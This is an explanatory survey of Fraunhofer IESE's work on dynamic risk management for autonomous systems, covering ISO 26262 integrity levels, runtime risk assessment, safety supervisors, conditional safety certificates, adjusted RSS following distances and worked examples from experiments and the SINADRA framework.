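# Dynamic risk management and safety supervisors for autonomous systems at Fraunhofer IESE

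## Why the group wants machines to assess risk while they operate

Dynamic risk management is an approach to safety in which an autonomous machine estimates, while it operates, how dangerous its situation is and which safety guarantees it can still give, and chooses its behaviour accordingly. In established practice, engineers settle these matters before release. They list the circumstances the machine may meet, assume the most dangerous plausible ones wherever they cannot know the real ones, and fix the machine's behaviour to suit. A driverless shuttle designed this way may keep the following distance needed on an icy road even when the road is dry. With dynamic risk management, the shuttle would assess the road's condition and adjust its distance to match. The approach also includes a safety supervisor, a separate component that monitors the main control function and intervenes when the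 risk is too high.

Much of this work comes from the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering (IESE) in Kaiserslautern, part of the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German applied-research organisation. The series began with *Safety Engineering for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), a six-page workshop paper by Rasmus Adler, Patrik Feth and Daniel Schneider. Adler has worked at IESE since 2006 and manages its programme on autonomous systems. Two conference papers followed in 2018. *A Context-Aware, Confidence-Disclosing and Fail-Operational Dynamic Risk Assessment Architecture* (Feth, Adler and Schneider) proposed a design for assessing risk at runtime, and *Towards safety-awareness and dynamic safety management* (Trapp, Weiß and Schneider) outlined a wider framework. Mario Trapp has since become director of a sister institute, Fraunhofer IKS. Feth's dissertation, *Dynamic Behavior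 Risk Assessment for Autonomous Systems*, appeared in 2020, as did *SINADRA*, in which Jan Reich and Trapp proposed a framework for estimating risk with Bayesian networks. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) combined this work in one overview.

### How engineers set a safety requirement before release

The established method for cars comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, which covers harm from malfunctioning electronics and software. The method starts with a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). In *SAHARA*, a doctoral thesis from IESE, Kemmann (2015) explains the procedure as given in the standard's first edition of 2011.

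The engineers first define the system under analysis. They list its hazards, which are misbehaviours observable at the level of the whole vehicle, such as a car speeding up without a command. They separately list operational situations in which such misbehaviour could hurt someone. Each pairing of a hazard with a situation is a hazardous event, which they rate for severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from S0 for no injuries to S3 for injuries that may well be fatal. Exposure is the share of its operating time that the vehicle spends in the situation, with E2 for less than 1%, E3 for 1% to 10%, and E4 for more than 10%. Controllability is based on the share of drivers or other road users who could avert the harm, with C1 for at least 99%, C2 for at least 90%, and C3 for less than 90%.

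Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the function. The standard gives the grades in a table, but if no rating is zero, you can also find the grade by adding the three class numbers. A total of ten means ASIL D, nine C, eight B and seven A. Anything lower is "QM", for which ordinary quality management is enough.

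Behind the grades stands a simple formula. Kemmann writes risk as

Risk = (λ × E × C) × S

where λ is the rate at which the system fails and the other letters are the three ratings. The engineers do not rate λ, because λ is what the integrity level has to hold down. The worse the other three factors, the rarer the failure must be, and the more work the manufacturer has to put into making it rare.

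Each hazardous event leads to a safety goal, a top-level requirement that carries the event's grade. If several situations lead to the same goal, the goal takes the highest of their grades. This is because the car uses the same controller in every situation, and software developed to level B stays at level B even when the car nears a pedestrian crossing, where level C is required.

### One fault in a street and in a yard

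The rows below describe a cruise control that accelerates by itself. The first two are a teaching example from the lecture slides *Resilience Revisited* (Trapp, 2025). The third is only an illustration, with the car in an empty yard, where the likely outcome is a dented fence and a bruised driver.

| Situation | Exposure | Controllability | Severity | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City street, stopping at a pedestrian crossing | E4 | C3 | S2 | ASIL C |
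| Highway | E4 | C1 | S3 | ASIL B |
| Empty yard (illustrative) | E2 | C2 | S1 | QM |

Trapp's safety goal is to avoid any unintended acceleration of more than 2 m/s² that lasts more than one second, and it takes ASIL C from the street. The goal then holds in the yard too, at the same grade, although a fault there threatens hardly anyone. (For a real analysis of a similar fault there is *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Accelerator Control System* (2018), a report for the US Department of Transportation on errant throttle signals in fuel-cell hybrids.)

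Exposure measures how much of its working life the car spends in a place. Once the car is standing in the yard, that long-run frequency has no bearing on the danger. If the car can determine where it is, the risk rating can instead use the probability that it is in a given situation at that moment. In Trapp's runtime version of the example, an inference step uses position data and maps to estimate the probability of each situation, and the risk rating follows from these probabilities.

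If the car could be certain which situation it was in, exposure would go to the top of the scale for that situation and to nothing for all the others. The street would keep its ASIL C. The yard would rise from QM to ASIL A (4 + 2 + 1 = 7), still two grades below the C that governed it when the design also had to cover the street. By contrast, a situation so rare that it rates E1, in which the fault is deadly and nobody can control it, gets only ASIL A before release (1 + 3 + 3 = 7). For a car that is in that situation, the sum is 10 and the grade is ASIL D. Runtime assessment can therefore relax requirements, because the worst case no longer sets them for every situation, but it can also tighten them, because rarity no longer lowers the grade of the situation the car is in.

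Runtime assessment appears to conflict with ISO 26262, because it works with finely divided situations and the standard warns engineers against describing situations in so much detail that the integrity level drops inappropriately. Kemmann's account of the rule shows why it is needed. Say the city street takes up 15% of operating time, and an engineer divides it by weather, light and traffic into twenty equal slices. Each slice is now below 1%, so exposure falls from E4 to E2 and ASIL C becomes ASIL A, although pedestrians are no safer. A runtime assessment avoids this error only because it does not count a slice as rare while the car is in it. It also has to recognise the slice correctly. A car that mistakes a street for an empty yard will relax its safety requirements where they are needed, so Trapp's slides attach an integrity level to the position and map data themselves.

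### Should a machine compute integrity levels?

Computing an integrity level during operation is odd, because the level grades development work and nobody can redevelop a controller while the machine is running. But a current risk estimate has other uses. According to Schneider and colleagues, the machine can keep operating with a fault that would otherwise force it to stop, if the fault matters little in the present situation. It can also change the situation, for instance by slowing down, so that harm becomes less severe or easier to avoid.

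Peter Liggesmeyer and Adler of IESE and Richard Hawkins of the University of York raised two questions for a 2021 DATE conference session, *Dynamic Risk Assessment in Autonomous Systems*. They asked how far design-time methods could serve for risk management at runtime, and whether algorithms that determine integrity levels at runtime are reasonable at all. In their announcement, they note that standards define "risk" either as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm or as "effect of uncertainty on objectives". Integrity levels correspond to the first definition. They also note a moral difficulty, which is that somebody has to decide how safe is safe enough. Manufacturers face that decision in any case. *Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum, Reich and colleagues, 2023) observes that they must specify risk acceptance criteria for automated driving, while current standards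 give only implicit guidance on avoiding unreasonable risk.

In Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), Trapp distinguished between applying rules about risk at runtime and deciding what risk is acceptable. The limit on unintended acceleration, for example, has two parameters, the acceleration in m/s² and its duration in seconds. A runtime system may recalculate both for the current context, but only with formulas that engineers wrote and judged acceptable beforehand. In his words, "we reason about risk and define rules that the system will follow". He found no existing approach in which the machine itself decides what risk is acceptable, and he thought that was a good thing. His distinction is sound, and it shows that "dynamic risk assessment" in this literature means evaluating a metric that people chose in advance. Trapp still used bolder wording in his 2025 slides, which refer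 to hazard analysis and risk assessment "@ Runtime".

### The two arguments for moving the assessment

The group first argues that nobody can analyse an open environment completely in advance. Feth's dissertation defines autonomous systems by their ability to behave adequately in situations that no one anticipated. Some uncertainty about their behaviour is therefore unavoidable, and a risk assessment that depends on exhaustive analysis during development is not feasible. Feth and colleagues had already argued in 2018 that existing standards were written for stand-alone systems under manual control, whereas future vehicles will drive themselves and cooperate with one another. Schneider and colleagues give the example of a firm that builds a baler able to steer the tractor pulling it. The firm may know the interface to another firm's tractor but know nothing about the safety properties of the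 tractor's functions.

This argument is weaker than it seems, because engineers also build the runtime model before release, and a hazard that none of them imagined will be missing from it just as it will be missing from the HARA. During operation, the machine can only find out the values of variables that somebody thought to include, such as whether the road is wet, whether a person is near, or what the partner machine can guarantee. Schneider and colleagues nearly concede this when they describe their runtime certificates as structuring the unknown context "into a series of foreseen variants". The approach therefore helps with conditions that engineers can foresee but can't settle before release. There are many of these, and they are probably more common than unforeseen conditions, for which the approach offers little beyond a cautious default.

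The second and stronger argument is that worst-case assumptions reduce performance, sometimes greatly. A vehicle's braking distance is v²/2a, where v is speed and a is deceleration. At 50 km/h, it is about 12 metres on a dry road, assuming roughly 8 m/s², and about 32 metres on a slippery one, assuming 3 m/s². A designer who must choose one distance for all weather will choose the longer one. Trapp makes this objection to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a widely discussed set of distance rules for automated cars, whose deceleration parameter should differ between dry asphalt and snow. In some places, worst-case assumptions make a machine useless. Trapp's example is a people mover that halts whenever a pedestrian comes too close, and so would never get going again after halting in a crowd.

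Adler made the same case to the public in Fraunhofer's *On the road with autonomous vehicles* (2023), where he described the aim as an understanding of risk that "does not calculate the worst case and thus does not overestimate all risks". The release cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body, for the claim that self-driving cars safer than human drivers would have to give up speed and comfort. It also mentions pilot studies by German carmakers in which passengers found the vehicles slow and hesitant, without naming them. This is thin support for a claim about the whole industry, but it is hardly in dispute that worst-case assumptions make vehicles more cautious. Haupt (2025), in *Shifting Risk Assessment from Design Time to Runtime for Highly Automated Vehicles*, a dissertation that Liggesmeyer supervised, adds that a worst-case design relies heavily on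 a human driver to take over, and at higher levels of automation there is no such driver. Trapp and Weiß made the strongest claim in *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* (2019), arguing that static methods would make it impossible to develop autonomous systems at reasonable cost.

### What design-time assurance has going for it

Haupt also grants that the worst-case method yields a robust design that guarantees safety. Schildbach (2018) points out in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* that functional safety rests on several decades of practical experience in aerospace, the process industry and elsewhere. Its evidence is complete before the product exposes anyone to danger, so reviewers can find a mistake in the argument on paper. A fixed limit also makes behaviour predictable. The car always keeps 32 metres, so an accident investigator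 need not reconstruct its estimate of the weather. An independent assessor can also check a finite set of documents against a finite set of requirements. Once behaviour depends on an estimate of the situation, the assessor must examine every variant of the behaviour and the estimator that picks among them.

The weakness in the defence is the list of situations. Kemmann found that engineers in practice drew up their hazard analyses largely with creativity techniques and described situations in everyday language, so the results depended on the experience of the people taking part. Under either approach, an assessor can confirm that the evidence covers every situation on the list, but not that the list includes every situation that could occur.

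The group still wants assurance before release. In *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, Reich, Schneider and colleagues move only the final step of certification to runtime and say that assurance is necessary both before release and at runtime. They use the Conditional Safety Certificate (ConSert), a machine-readable certificate that grants a guarantee if stated conditions hold. Engineers derive its contents from a complete safety argument during development, and safety experts or an authorised body are to issue it after a manual check. The machine then tests whether the conditions hold during operation. Haupt's framework is similar. An extended HARA, a formal model of the relevant knowledge and a set of safety rules come first, and during operation the vehicle monitors its surroundings and applies the rules.

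Risk estimation needs equal preparation. According to Schneider and colleagues, developers must decide which features of a situation the machine observes, what assumptions it uses to predict how they will change, and how it rates the outcome. Adler set a stricter requirement in Fraunhofer IESE's *Autonomous or merely highly automated* (2019). He wrote that the components that monitor an AI-based function should be automated but not autonomous, so that engineers understand them and can argue for their dependability. This requirement is easy to meet for a certificate made of yes-or-no conditions but harder for a learned model of how pedestrians behave. The 2024 overview treats it as an open research question whether safety measures for AI-based models can be as effective as those for conventional software.

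### Earlier work

The idea of dividing a system this way predates the group's work. In 2001, Lui Sha described a control system in which a complex, high-performance controller normally operates the system, and a simple, well-verified one takes over before the system leaves the region from which the simple one can recover it. All the safety evidence concerns the simple part. John Rushby went further in 2008 and proposed runtime certification, in which some of the checking happens while the system operates. Schneider and colleagues credit him as one of the first to use safety contracts for runtime monitoring, though still within a single system.

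The name "dynamic risk management" also has a precedent in a framework that Zeshan Kurd and colleagues proposed in 2009 for controlling aircraft engines. They reasoned that limits fixed before deployment may no longer be right once an engine degrades or fails in an unexpected way, so the controller should manage its risk during operation. Tim Kelly of the University of York co-wrote the 2009 paper, and in 2020 he worked with Reich and Schneider on engineering runtime safety monitors.

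## The safety supervisor and the architecture around it

Sha's simple controller can recover a system only from states that engineers worked out beforehand. Engineers can't list all such states for public roads, because other drivers do unexpected things. In 2017, Feth, Schneider and Adler drew on Sha, Rushby and others to propose a framework for designing a component that would do a similar job in open environments, which they called a safety supervisor.

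Their reason was that a controller that uses artificial intelligence is difficult to verify. Testers have no complete specification against which to check a neural network that recognises people in camera images, because nobody can write one. Without adequate verification, the manufacturer lacks the evidence to argue that the vehicle is safe. If the vehicle has a supervisor, the manufacturer can accept that the controller may issue a dangerous command, but must prove that the supervisor always recognises the danger in time to avert it. This helps only if the supervisor is easier to verify than the controller, and Feth, Schneider and Adler conceded that designing an adequate supervisor is a challenge in itself.

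Their framework therefore divides the supervisor into parts that designers can fill with exchangeable solutions. A team with a better way to predict how other cars will move could insert it, leave the other parts unchanged and compare the new supervisor with the old one. The framework comes with a metamodel, a general model of what such supervisors consist of. As an example, Feth, Schneider and Adler derived a supervisor from ISO 22839, a 2013 standard for systems that brake a car when it is about to hit the vehicle ahead.

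### Time to collision

A common measure for this kind of danger is time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed. Suppose a car is driving at 20 m/s, 24 metres behind a lorry doing 12 m/s. The closing speed is 8 m/s, so the time to collision is three seconds. A supervisor set to brake at two seconds does not act yet. One second later the gap is 16 metres, the time to collision is two seconds, and the supervisor brakes. On a dry road, braking at 8 m/s², the car slows to the lorry's speed while the gap shrinks by 4 metres. On a slippery road, at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by almost 11 metres, so the car still avoids the lorry.

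The same threshold comes too late on the slippery road once the closing speed exceeds 12 m/s, but suffices on the dry road up to 32 m/s. The measure also misses some dangers. Two cars travelling at 30 m/s, 5 metres apart, have no closing speed, so their time to collision is infinite. If the front car brakes hard and the rear car brakes equally hard half a second later, the rear car needs 15 metres more to stop and hits the front car.

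Feth and colleagues built their 2018 architecture around collision metrics and gave the risk assessment three properties. It is context-aware, meaning that it takes the circumstances into account, unlike the two-second threshold. It is also confidence-disclosing, meaning that it indicates how far each result can be trusted. If the sensors in the example measure the gap to within 4 metres and the closing speed to within 2 m/s, the true time to collision lies anywhere between 2 and 4.7 seconds. A component that receives only the figure "3" has no information that braking may already be due. Finally, the assessment is fail-operational, meaning that it continues after a fault. Many machines can switch off when a fault occurs, but a supervisor that did so would leave the car unprotected just when something had gone wrong.

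Feth's dissertation then applied metrics for the controllability and severity of collisions. According to Schneider and colleagues, these metrics had to work in any driving situation, so they left out road layout, weather, light, traffic rules and how road users react to one another. Reich and Trapp designed SINADRA to add this missing context.

### What the supervisor does when it intervenes

Törngren, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* that simply stopping can be dangerous in a tunnel or in the left lane of a motorway. Their design, from KTH in Stockholm, gives the supervisor enough driving ability to finish a short manoeuvre, such as pulling over to the side of the road. They thought duplicating the main driving function instead would do little for assurance, because a copy would be as hard to verify as the original.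 With two different versions, the car would need some way to choose between them when their outputs differed. The supervisor should therefore use simpler, deterministic methods that engineers can understand.

The KTH design assesses traffic risk dynamically in the nominal channel. The supervisor monitors that channel for critical errors and takes over when it finds one. The IESE group puts risk assessment outside the nominal function, which makes the assessment independent of that function but also makes the part outside more complicated.

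### The dynamic risk management loop

By 2024, the supervisor had become part of a larger scheme. Schneider and colleagues describe dynamic risk management (DRM) as a loop of four steps that computer scientists already used for self-managing systems: monitor, analyse, plan and execute.

Monitoring gathers information about the machine's surroundings, its health and its partners' guarantees. Information about the surroundings comes from the machine's own sensors or from other systems, such as roadside equipment. The analysis consists of dynamic risk assessment (DRA) and dynamic capability assessment (DCA). DRA treats the machine as a black box and estimates what a given behaviour or fault would lead to in the present situation. DCA determines what the machine and its partners can currently guarantee. Dynamic risk control (DRC) then plans a response that keeps the machine safe at the best performance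 it can reach, and the machine carries out the plan.

If a delivery robot has a worn brake, DCA lowers the robot's guaranteed deceleration. DRA rates the consequences as minor in an empty warehouse aisle and serious at a school gate. DRC can then maintain the robot's speed in the aisle and reduce it at the gate, whereas a conventional design might have taken the robot out of service as soon as it detected the wear.

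The loop runs beside the nominal function, which has its own safety rules. DRM adjusts parameters in those rules that engineers would otherwise have fixed before release. The loop and the nominal function rely on the same perception component, which is a weak point. Törngren and colleagues made it a design principle to avoid faults that disable the nominal channel and the supervisor together. If the shared perception component misses a pedestrian, neither can react, and improving the risk model will not help.

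Schneider and colleagues propose measuring the uncertainty of perception during operation. High uncertainty would lower the capability rating or raise the risk rating, so that a convoy of lorries, for example, would increase its spacing. They acknowledge that the measured uncertainty is often so high that the machine would react too frequently, and they cite work that reduces it by combining estimates from successive moments. The approach helps when a detection is doubtful, but less when a network is confidently wrong, unless the uncertainty estimate itself reveals the error.

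### A tractor, a baler and their certificates

The group's most developed method for DCA is the Conditional Safety Certificate (ConSert). Its standard example is a round baler that steers a tractor whose safety properties the baler's maker does not know. The tractor pulls the baler, which gathers cut grass or straw and presses it into bales. Tractor implement management lets the baler set the tractor's speed and steering angle, and the baler may use a third firm's scanner to find the rows of cut material.

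Somebody has to be responsible for the combination, because safe machines do not automatically add up to a safe team. Schneider and colleagues assume that the industry has agreed to give this role to the maker of the baling application. Its engineers begin with a hazard analysis of the whole combination, in which the tractor might accelerate or steer without a valid command. They deal with causes inside the baler by conventional means. They turn every outside cause into a demand on the partner machine, and write down which guarantee the baler can give if the partners meet which demands. An invented certificate might read:

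- Full working speed, if the tractor guarantees both steering and speed control at a high integrity level AND the scanner guarantees its row data.
- Walking pace, if the tractor guarantees both at a medium level.
- No automatic control in any other case.

When a farmer couples the machines, they evaluate their certificates from the bottom up. The scanner and the tractor determine and report their guarantees, and the baler checks these against its demands. If dust later blocks the scanner, its guarantee lapses and the baler slows to walking pace. Without such certificates, a manufacturer would have to assume the worst tractor on the market and either limit every combination to walking pace or forbid automatic control.

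McGeorge and Glomsrud (2025), in *A modular risk concept for complex systems*, give some independent support for this modular approach. At DNV, a Norwegian assurance company, they tried to write a single safety argument for an autonomous ferry and found it unworkable, because there were too many dependencies and the companies involved did not necessarily want to share their details. They divided the argument into contracts, each pairing a guarantee with the assumptions it needs. These contracts serve assurance in general and are not certificates that the ferry evaluates as it sails, but the baler could use one of the same checks, which is whether one party's guarantee could be true while the assumption that relies on it is false. For example, the tractor's steering guarantee may be true but cover only level ground, while the baler's contract assumes the same steering on a slope.

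ConSerts also depend on shared formats, and Schneider and colleagues call the lack of them a significant obstacle. If a baler cannot read the tractor's certificate, it has to operate under worst-case assumptions.

### Adjusting the distances of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Cars offer a similar opportunity. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye published in 2017, prescribes a minimum distance to the car in front:

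d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)² / 2b − v₂² / 2B

Here v₁ is the speed of the rear car and v₂ that of the front car. The rear car responds after time ρ and may accelerate at up to a before then. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most B. Unlike time to collision, the formula requires a distance between the cars even when both travel at the same speed.

The table shows what happens if the car can set b and B to suit the state of the road. Both cars travel at 14 m/s (about 50 km/h), the response time is half a second and a is 2 m/s². All values are invented.

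| What the car knows | b (m/s²) | B (m/s²) | Minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so one setting covers all weather | 3 | 8 | 32.5 m |
| The road is dry | 6 | 8 | 13.8 m |
| The road is slippery | 3 | 4 | 20.3 m |

The distance also shrinks on a slippery road, because the all-weather setting assumes that the rear car brakes as if on ice and the front car as if on dry asphalt. Two cars on the same road will rarely differ that much, although a patch of ice could cause it. But if a car misclassifies a slippery road as dry, it keeps a distance of 13.8 metres when it needs 20.3.

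Schneider and colleagues suggest this use of DRM because human drivers break the RSS rules quite often. A car that applies the rules rigidly in such traffic may drive too cautiously, and the researchers doubt that this caution always makes it safer.

Trapp and Weiß's "dynamic safety management" has the same purpose as DRM. *Towards Dynamic Safety Management for Autonomous Systems* describes a system that assesses its own safety and optimises its performance during operation. The two approaches differ mainly in emphasis. The 2018 outline of dynamic safety management concentrated on handling a system's own errors according to their current risk, while DRM gives equal weight to the surroundings and to partner machines.

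### Assuring the risk estimator

A supervisor makes verification easier only if it is simpler than the controller, but good risk estimates make it more complex. Time to collision and RSS do not account for how road users react to one another. A model that predicts whether a pedestrian will step off the kerb can account for this, but if engineers train it on data, they face the same verification problem that the supervisor was supposed to avoid. Adler (2020) said in *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments* that it was still unclear how to assure that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all risks.

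The group arranges the protection in layers. The outer layers may use AI and need not meet a high integrity level. Engineers build and verify the last layer in the traditional way, and this layer is responsible for safety. Ideally, the outer layers work so well that the last one rarely has to act.

This is a reasonable answer on safety, but it limits what the outer layers can gain. Suppose the last layer enforces the all-weather distance of 32.5 metres, and a learned estimator correctly determines that the road is dry and 13.8 metres would be enough. The last layer still brakes if the car closes to 30 metres. The estimator can make the ride smoother, for instance by slowing the car early so that the last layer does not have to brake hard, but it cannot bring the car closer than the worst case permits.

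The last layer can change the limit itself only if it has information as dependable as its own software, and ConSerts could provide some of that information. Schneider and colleagues expect that developers can build DCA to a high integrity level without much trouble, because the certificates use simple yes-or-no logic and come from familiar safety methods. If a sufficiently dependable sensor reported a dry road, the last layer could switch the limit from 32.5 metres to 13.8. Performance gains that would pass a strict safety assessment therefore probably come more from a few well-measured conditions than from elaborate models of risk.

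A different kind of safety argument would let the limit move further. *A Safety Argument Fragment Towards Safe Deployment of Performant Automated Driving Systems* (Gyllenhammar, Rodrigues de Campos and Törngren, 2025) proposes starting from a quantitative risk norm, a budget that sets a maximum frequency for accidents of each severity. Developers estimate how likely each kind of accident is and restrict the car's decisions so that the totals stay within the budget. The car then doesn't have to assume the worst everywhere. But the argument holds only if the car's model of the situation is reliable and its uncertainty estimates are accurate, which the paper lists as an open research problem, especially where the model relies on machine learning. The paper counts Feth's work among the promising approaches to building such a model, but notes that these approaches consider only the external situation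 and not what the vehicle itself can do. DCA would have to assess the vehicle's capabilities.

A designer therefore has to choose between a simple last layer, whose limits cap performance, and an estimator that sets the limits but must itself be assured. Fraunhofer's own *Taxonomy of Safe Uncertainty Handling in the Context of Dynamic Risk Management* (2024) starts from the same difficulty, which is that usefulness and safety often conflict when conditions are uncertain.

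### Deciding which risk is acceptable

Even a perfect risk estimate does not determine what the machine should do. A car behind a cyclist on a narrow road can squeeze past, swing into the oncoming lane or wait. Somebody must have decided how to weigh the cyclist's risk against an oncoming driver's before the car can rank the first two options, and how much risk a saved minute is worth before it can rank either against waiting.

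Adler called this "artificial morality" in a talk for a German transport research association, which he summarised in SafeTRANS's *Künstliche Moral im dynamischen Risikomanagement*. In classical systems, engineers programmed any moral decisions explicitly, or the machine followed a person's instructions. An autonomous system encounters too many situations for engineers to judge each one, so the way it selects measures, balances risks and trades them against benefits amounts to a moral position. Adler distinguished everyday balancing of this kind from dilemmas in which a car must choose whom to hit. He wanted research into methods for aligning this balancing with individual and social values.

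A 2022 EU regulation cited by Salem and colleagues requires manufacturers to set acceptance criteria. With driver assistance, the human driver served as an implicit standard, because a driver who could overrule the system could keep the risk at its usual level. Automated driving removes that standard. Salem and colleagues offer a way to compare a vehicle's actual risk with given criteria, but they do not address how to set the criteria, because that involves negotiation across society.

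Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* that automated vehicles must cause less harm overall than human drivers, but that this is not sufficient. They imagine automated cars that halve total deaths, but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. Few people would accept such cars. Koopman and Widen therefore also require, among other conditions, that the vehicle not shift risk onto vulnerable groups or drive negligently. McGeorge and Glomsrud summarise the pair's wider position as a redefinition of safety, in which a system is safe if it satisfies a set of constraints, and sufficient risk reduction is typically only one of them.

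The objection matters more for DRM than for a fixed design. A car that always keeps 32.5 metres leaves a large margin unused on dry days, whereas a car that controls its risk from moment to moment could use that margin to take more risk elsewhere. If its only target were an average over the whole fleet, very low risk on empty motorways could offset a higher risk outside a school and keep the average low. Gyllenhammar and colleagues see nothing in their approach that prevents developers from adding limits for specific situations, and DRC would need such limits.

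Some constraints do not fit into a risk estimate. McGeorge and Glomsrud discuss Koopman and Widen's example of robotaxis that got in the way of emergency services. A robotaxi standing in front of a fire station may pose almost no danger to its passengers or anyone nearby, so a DRA that assesses collision risk would rate the situation as safe, even though the robotaxi could delay help to people in a burning building across town. McGeorge and Glomsrud would have the robotaxi separately guarantee that it stays out of emergency lanes, however low its own risk estimate is.

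## Experiments and simulations of risk assessment at runtime

Feth's dissertation, defended in Kaiserslautern in 2019, gave the group its general scheme of observing a situation, predicting how it will develop and rating the outcome. The prediction can rest on a simple assumption, for example that every car holds its speed or obeys the traffic rules, according to *D4.1 Safety Analysis Concept and Methodology for EDDI development* (2021), a report by the University of Hull and IESE from SESAME, an EU research project on teams of robots.

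A HARA rates severity and controllability for a category of situations, whereas Feth's collision metrics rate them for the vehicles present at a given moment, based only on how road users are moving.

A controllability metric based only on speed and distance leaves out context that affects risk. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 40 metres from a stationary lorry. To stop in time, it must brake at v²/2d, or 5 m/s², and the metric could use this figure. The car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road but only 3 m/s² on a slippery one, where it will hit the lorry. The metric is 5 m/s² in both cases, and it stays the same whether the traffic light ahead is green or about to turn red. Because it leaves out this context, developers can use the same metric on motorways, in car parks and at junctions without adapting it.

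Feth built the Risk Metric Calculator to compare risk metrics. It divides the area around a vehicle into a grid, marks the cells that vehicles occupy now or will occupy shortly, and calculates the chosen metrics from the grid. In a master's thesis at IESE, *Dynamic risk assessment at intersections*, Koneti (2018) used the tool on a junction in the traffic simulator SUMO. Existing metrics rate the risk to a single vehicle, so Koneti had to define a new version of time to collision for the junction as a whole. Koneti also used ConSerts to determine whether the available information was good enough to assess the risk at a given level of confidence.

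### A neural network trained on a video game

The calculator needs the position of every vehicle. In *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Vehicles of Higher Automation Levels by Deep Learning*, Feth, Akram and colleagues (2018) tried to estimate risk directly from camera images instead. They wanted a second source of risk estimates that would not share the faults of radar and lidar.

The researchers collected images in Grand Theft Auto V, a commercial video game with city and country roads, more than 500 vehicle models and pedestrians who act at random. Two virtual cameras sat 16 centimetres apart on a car's bonnet, and an algorithm estimated distances from differences between the two images. The game could draw only one view at a time, so the second image came 88 milliseconds after the first. The researchers recorded 110,152 scenes and kept 106,170 after discarding pairs that did not match.

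The Risk Metric Calculator then gave each scene a risk value based on time headway, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the car's own speed. A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 metres behind another, has a headway of 1.5 seconds. The formula ignores the speed of the vehicle in front and so treats it as stationary. The researchers took the reciprocal, so that a higher number means more risk, capped it at 20 and scaled it to run from 0 to 1. They knew that the metric overestimates risk, but a more refined one would have rated most scenes as harmless, and they would have needed far more images to collect enough dangerous ones.

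They trained a convolutional neural network, a type widely used for images, on 70% of the scenes and set aside 10% for validation and 20% for testing. To judge the result, they counted a scene as critical if the headway was below 1.5 seconds.

| | Critical scene | Uncritical scene |
|---|---|---|
| Network predicts critical | 67,052 | 19,069 (false alarms) |
| Network predicts uncritical | 9,737 (misses) | 10,312 |

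The network classified 72.87% of the 106,170 scenes correctly. Because 76,789 of the scenes were critical, labelling every scene critical would have been right in 72.3% of them, or 575 fewer scenes. Calculations from the table also show that the network recognised 87% of the critical scenes but only 35% of the uncritical ones, so a car that braked whenever the network classified a scene as critical would have braked in almost two thirds of the uncritical scenes.

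Even these figures may overstate the network's performance. The paper's conclusion reports the accuracy as a test-set result, but the four numbers add up to the size of the whole data set, including the scenes on which the network trained. An earlier network by Wang and Kato reached 70.77% on dashboard videos that three people had labelled, but it sorted scenes into three classes, so the two results are hardly comparable.

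Feth and colleagues identified a mismatch between camera and calculator as a major reason for the poor performance. In one scene, the car was passing a vehicle that had already left the camera's view. The calculator still treated that vehicle as the nearest and rated the scene 0.75. The network apparently based its rating of 0.39 on a vehicle further ahead.

The mismatch could also explain the false alarms. The threshold, a headway of 1.5 seconds, corresponds to only 0.033 on the scaled metric. A network trained to minimise squared error tends to predict the average value of scenes that look alike. If one in ten roads that look empty had a hidden car alongside, rated 0.5, and the other nine were rated 0, the average would be 0.05 and the network would classify all ten as critical. The test results also suggest that the threshold was too fine for this network, because the mean squared error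 of 0.0147 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12, almost four times the threshold.

The researchers concluded that the method was "still far from what can be considered as usable in a safety-critical context" and recommended such a network only as an addition to more conservative systems. A better camera set-up might have improved the results, but the network would still have learned a metric based only on distance and speed.

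### How SINADRA estimates risk

A driver who sees a pedestrian waiting at a crossing expects the car in front to brake, even if it has not yet slowed down. The *SINADRA* framework aims to imitate this reasoning with Bayesian networks, which connect visible causes, such as the pedestrian, with the behaviour they make more likely.

In *Towards a Software Component to Perform Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment*, Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021) turned the idea into open-source software that works in four steps. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, one car follows another at 14 m/s with a gap of 6 metres.

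The software first identifies the class of situation, here one car following another towards a pedestrian crossing.

It then predicts what the driver in front intends to do. Say a pedestrian is about to step out on 10% of such approaches. The camera reports a pedestrian in 90% of these cases, but also in 20% of the cases in which nobody is about to cross. If the camera reports one, the probability that somebody is about to cross is

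0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3

The driver in front brakes with a probability of 60% if somebody is about to cross and 3% otherwise. The probability of braking is therefore 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 0.03, or 22%.

In the third step, the software generates a distribution of trajectories because drivers brake differently. Suppose that 70% of braking drivers brake at 4 m/s² and 30% at 7 m/s², and that the following car responds after half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². If the front car brakes at 4 m/s², the gap shrinks by little more than a metre. If it brakes at 7 m/s², the following car needs a gap of 7 metres to avoid a collision, but the gap is only 6 metres.

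The last step combines these results into a risk. The probability of a collision is 22% × 30%, or 6.6%. The cars would hit each other at a closing speed of 3.5 m/s (about 13 km/h), which would probably cause a dent but no serious injury.

| What the car knows | Somebody about to cross | Front car brakes | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the camera | 10% | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Camera reports a pedestrian | 33% | 22% | 6.6% |
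| Camera reports no pedestrian | 1.4% | 3.8% | 1.1% |

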